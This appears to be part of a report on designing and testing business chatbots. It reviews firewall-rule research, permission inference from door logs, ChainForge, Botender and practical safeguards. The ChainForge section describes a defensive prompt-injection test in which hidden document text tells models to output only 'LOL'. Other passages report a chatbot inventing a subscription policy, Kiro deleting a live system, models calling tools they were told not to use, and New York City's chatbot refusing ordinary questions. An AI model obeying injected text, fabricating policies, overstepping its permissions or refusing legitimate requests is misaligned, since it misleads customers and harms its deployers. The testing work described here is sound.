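Firewall administrators must also turn a policy into technical rules. *Systematic review of automatic translation of high-level security policy into firewall rules* (Kovačević, Štengl and Groš, 2022) found that attempts to automate this step had had little success. Its example of a policy is that only workstations inside the office may browse the web. A deployer can give a language model such a sentence without translating it. But an auditor then has no technical rules to inspect, and can only find out how the model interprets the sentence by testing the model.

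Research on firewall tools has often measured what administrators prefer. Voronkov, Martucci and Lindskog, in *System Administrators Prefer Command Line Interfaces, Don't They?*, surveyed 300 people who worked or had worked with firewalls and found that only 32% preferred typing commands. Karlstad University's *Firewalls* describes formulas by Voronkov and colleagues that measure how usable a set of firewall rules is. The results correlated strongly with administrators' own impressions. Neither study shows which interface leads to fewer errors. Wool's counts are a reason not to assume that easier interfaces do, because the Cisco firewalls had fewer errors although they were harder to learn.

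### Finding missing rules in records of use

Software can find an error only if it has some evidence of what people intended. In *A user study of policy creation in a flexible access-control system*, Bauer, Cranor and colleagues (2008) asked people in an office what access they ideally wanted to allow and compared this with their actual policies. They remark that researchers had seldom tried to find out which policies people want.

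Interviews take time, so Bauer describes a way to infer intentions from records. At Carnegie Mellon University, people used their smartphones to open about 35 doors. Suppose Alice, Bob, Charlie and David all open door A, and everyone except Bob also opens door C. Because most people who use door A also use door C, a program infers that Bob should probably have access to door C too. If the owner of door C agrees, she can give Bob permission before he gets locked out.

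The researchers simulated this with 16 months of real records, covering 10,911 accesses by 25 people. At a reasonable setting, about 70% of the program's predictions were correct, and it found about 55% of the missing permissions. In an office with 100 missing permissions, it would make about 79 suggestions, 55 right and 24 wrong, and miss the other 45 permissions. In the simulation, the program reduced the number of long waits for access by 44%.

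This comes closer than the laboratory tests to showing fewer failures in use, since the records came from people doing their ordinary work. However, the program looked only for missing permissions, and with chatbots the more dangerous error is usually an unintended one. A vendor could use similar records to find tools that a chatbot never needs, like the map service on the divorce-advice app. It should then ask the owner whether to disconnect them, because suggestions like these can be wrong, as 24 were here.

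### ChainForge and testing on many cases

Early tools for writing chatbot instructions mostly let people try one question at a time. ChainForge, released in 2023, sends many combinations of prompts, inputs and models at once and displays the results together. The paper *ChainForge* (Arawjo, Swoopes and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary developer whose writing assistant has three commands (expand, shorten and rewrite). She worries that the model might obey instructions contained in a document's text, so she writes several attacks that tell it to output only "LOL". She tries them on four models and collects three replies each time. If she wrote five attacks, for example, and tried each with all three commands, she would have 3 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 180 replies, far more than most people would collect by hand.

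A few lines of code then count the replies that begin with "LOL". The test used real models from 2023. GPT-4 resisted best, and GPT-3.5 came close. The imaginary team chooses GPT-3.5 because it costs less.

Successful attacks were easy to count here because each one produced a particular word. To count invented refund policies, a program would first need someone to define a correct answer, and people may disagree about what that is. Arawjo and colleagues found that even people with the same scenario and criteria interpreted and ranked the criteria very differently.

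"ChainForge: A Visual Toolkit for Prompt Engineering and LLM Hypothesis Testing" describes a laboratory study of people using the tool and interviews with others who had used it for their own work. People with a range of backgrounds, some from outside computing, tested ideas that mattered to them. This shows that non-specialists can run systematic tests when the software makes it easy, but not that their chatbots later failed less often.

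Some tools released after ChainForge offer more formal tests. With promptfoo, for example, a user lists prompts and expected outputs in a file and runs the whole set from a command line, a process that would be familiar to a programmer but probably not to a shop owner.

### Botender and deliberately awkward cases

Botender goes further by writing the test questions for its users. Kuo, Seering and colleagues (2026) designed it for groups on the chat platform Discord that want to shape a shared chatbot without writing code. They were motivated partly by an earlier study of more than 2,000 requests on a forum where communities ask programmers for bots. In that study, programmers who didn't know a community often struggled to understand what it wanted, despite their technical skill.

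A member proposes a task with a trigger, which determines when the bot responds, and an action, which determines what it does. Botender then searches the task for three common faults: ambiguous phrases, overly narrow wording, and rules that might harm the community, for instance by discouraging newcomers. The phrase "inappropriate language" is ambiguous because members may disagree about what it covers. For each suspected fault, a language model writes a message that should expose it. The bot answers, and another model checks whether the answer shows the fault. Botender presents five of the resulting cases to the members.

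Members vote on whether each reply is good or bad, and Botender saves the cases they vote on. When someone tests an edit, Botender reruns all the saved cases to check that the change hasn't broken something that used to work, which programmers call regression testing. Botender also keeps a history of edits that members can reverse, and by default a change needs three votes to go live.

Kuo and colleagues first asked 90 people to compare five of these cases with five ordinary test cases for the same instructions. Most found Botender's set better at revealing problems. When participants rated cases one at a time, the difference was smaller, with average scores of 4.1 and 3.5. They had not written the instructions and did not correct them to see whether the bot improved.

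In a second study, 31 people from six Discord communities used Botender for five days. They deployed 69 tasks and saved 800 cases, 95% of which Botender had generated. Specific cases prompted 59% of the edits, while general concerns prompted 37%. These figures partly reflect Botender's design, because it shows its cases to anyone who makes an edit and requires a vote on at least one before saving the edit. The researchers also paid each participant $100 and required at least one new or edited proposal a day.

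Thirty of the 31 participants wanted to keep using Botender. It may also have prevented some failures. In one group, members hesitated to approve a "gaslighting bot", presumably meant as a joke, after they saw that its replies dismissed people's feelings. But the researchers did not count bad replies on the six servers or compare these groups with others that wrote instructions without the generated cases. The study therefore shows that awkward cases lead people to revise their instructions, but it does not show that the revised bots fail less often.

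Botender also does not check for conflicts between tasks, although participants asked for this check. It handles one message at a time, so it cannot reveal failures that appear only in long conversations. One participant expected the bot to learn from a thumbs-down vote, but votes do not change the instructions. A shop owner who believed this could mark a wrong answer as bad and assume that the chatbot would not repeat it.

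Botender's designers had group chats in mind, but its method would also suit the educators who tested their chatbots mainly by playing a cooperative student. It could generate a student's demand for the answer even if the educator hadn't thought to test for one.

### Who can apply each measure

Experiments on authoring tools cover only part of what an organisation can do. The table lists five practical measures and what each party could contribute.

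| Measure | Model provider | Vendor | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter default templates | Train models to follow restrictions reliably | Write the template and offer it to existing customers | Keep the restrictions and add local rules |
| Version history and review | Announce model updates and keep old versions available | Record every change and allow its reversal | Have a second person approve changes |
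| Tests drawn from past failures | Test new models on failures that customers report | Run customers' tests again after every update | Supply the questions and correct answers |
| Narrow permissions | Leave optional tools off by default | Limit in code what each tool can do | Disconnect unneeded tools and restrict their accounts |
| Fixed answers to policy questions | Train models to recognise when a fixed answer applies | Send policy questions to approved text | Write the answers and keep them current |

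### Stricter templates

Stricter wording has the most experimental support of these measures, mainly from the laboratory tests on shop chatbots, though its effect varied by model. Chatbots in real classrooms also gave away answers less often when the teacher had added a rule against it, but other differences between the lessons may explain part of that.

A vendor is in the best position to apply the measure, because most website owners keep the template they receive. Existing customers would be harder to reach, since safer firewall defaults also seemed to help mainly people who started from scratch. A vendor could replace the old text on every site, but this might erase an owner's own rules, and Tessa's upgrade shows the risk of changing a chatbot's behaviour without its deployer's knowledge. It would be safer to show each owner the old and new text side by side and ask for approval.

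Strict rules can block legitimate use, as business owners found when New York City's chatbot refused ordinary questions about licences and trash. A vendor should therefore count wrongful refusals as well as misuse. A vendor with thousands of customers could give a random half of its new customers the stricter template and compare both kinds of failure in the conversation logs. This experiment would measure failures in actual use, and few deployers have enough conversations to run it themselves.

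### Version history and review

The argument for keeping records and reviewing changes rests mainly on incidents. xAI had a review process, but harmful instructions reached Grok anyway, once through a change elsewhere in the software. The software has to block unapproved changes, as Botender does, and the review has to cover everything that can alter the model's input, including code and documents.

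How well reviewers catch errors also depends on what they see. A colleague who reads "be generous with returns" may find nothing wrong with it, but would probably object to a sample conversation in which the chatbot lets a customer return a kettle two years after buying it. Several Botender users found that seeing the bot's replies helped them decide whether to approve a task. One said that people can misunderstand a prompt when they see only its wording.

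A history of changes helps shorten failures more than it helps prevent them. If an update makes a chatbot start swearing, a vendor with a complete record can restore the previous version at once and then find the change responsible. Deployers depend on vendors to keep this record, but the Playlab platform kept no history of the educators' prompts. A one-person shop also has no second reviewer, so it may have to rely on the vendor's tests.

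### Tests drawn from past failures

Saved tests are most useful when the owner edits the prompt or the provider updates the model. The owner may not hear about a model update, so the vendor should run the tests automatically.

Because a chatbot's answers vary, one run of each test is not enough. Suppose an edit raises the chance that the kitchenware shop's chatbot breaks its returns rule from 2% to 10% (invented figures). A single run has only a 10% chance of catching a failure. If the vendor runs the test 20 times, the chance of at least one failure is

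1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

But the old prompt would also fail at least once in 20 runs about 33% of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰), so about a third of harmless edits would set off a false alarm. If the vendor waits for two failures, false alarms drop to about 6%, but the test catches only 61% of the harmful edits. More runs would improve both figures but cost more.

It is still unclear how much such tests reduce failures in use. Among the university educators, chatbots that had more test conversations did not fail noticeably less, although few of those tests covered misuse. A collection of past failures would correct that imbalance because it would include awkward questions that real customers have asked. It would not cover new kinds of misuse, and a small deployer may have few failures to learn from. A vendor could pool failures from all its customers, provided it removes personal details first.

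### Narrow permissions

The theoretical case is strongest for limits on tools, because ordinary software enforces them whatever the model does. If the shop's order-lookup tool has no function for issuing refunds, neither the prompt's wording nor an injected instruction can make it issue one. A prompt instruction is a poor substitute, because models often call tools even when instructed to use none.

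Deciding how narrow to make the limits is harder. Permissions that are too tight can delay people, as they did at the Carnegie Mellon doors, and can also backfire. Reeder and colleagues warn that people who can't set the rule they want may become frustrated and grant more access than necessary. For example, an owner who can't work out from a confusing permission screen how to let a chatbot look up orders might give it full access to the database.

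Vendors can reduce this temptation by offering small, clearly named permissions, such as "look up one order after the customer gives its number", so that the deployer only has to choose among them. Such permissions would prevent harmful actions, such as Kiro's deletion of a live system, but not false statements, such as the advice New York City's chatbot gave businesses.

### Fixed answers

A deployer can have the software answer questions about rules with approved text instead of letting the model write the answer, which prevents the model from inventing a policy in response to those questions. Cursor's chatbot could not have made up a limit of one device per subscription if the software had answered questions about unexpected logouts with a fixed reply or passed them to a member of staff.

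The software still has to recognise which questions a prewritten answer fits. In one task that a research lab created in Botender, the bot answers questions about where the lab is by giving the building and room number and explaining how to request access. The instructions contain these facts, but a language model decides whether a question is about the lab's location, so it could give the location in reply to a different question. The model also writes the final reply, whereas a stricter design would copy the approved text word for word.

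Tessa's "healthy snacks" advice and Olive's remarks about its mother show that a fixed answer can be wrong or unsuitable. A fixed answer also goes out of date without anyone noticing, so if the lab moves, the chatbot will send every visitor to the old room. The deployer has to keep the text current because only the deployer knows when a policy changes, but the vendor can help by giving each answer an expiry date. When a shop's answer about returns expires, for example, the chatbot would refer customers to a person until someone at the shop confirms that the returns period is still 30 days.
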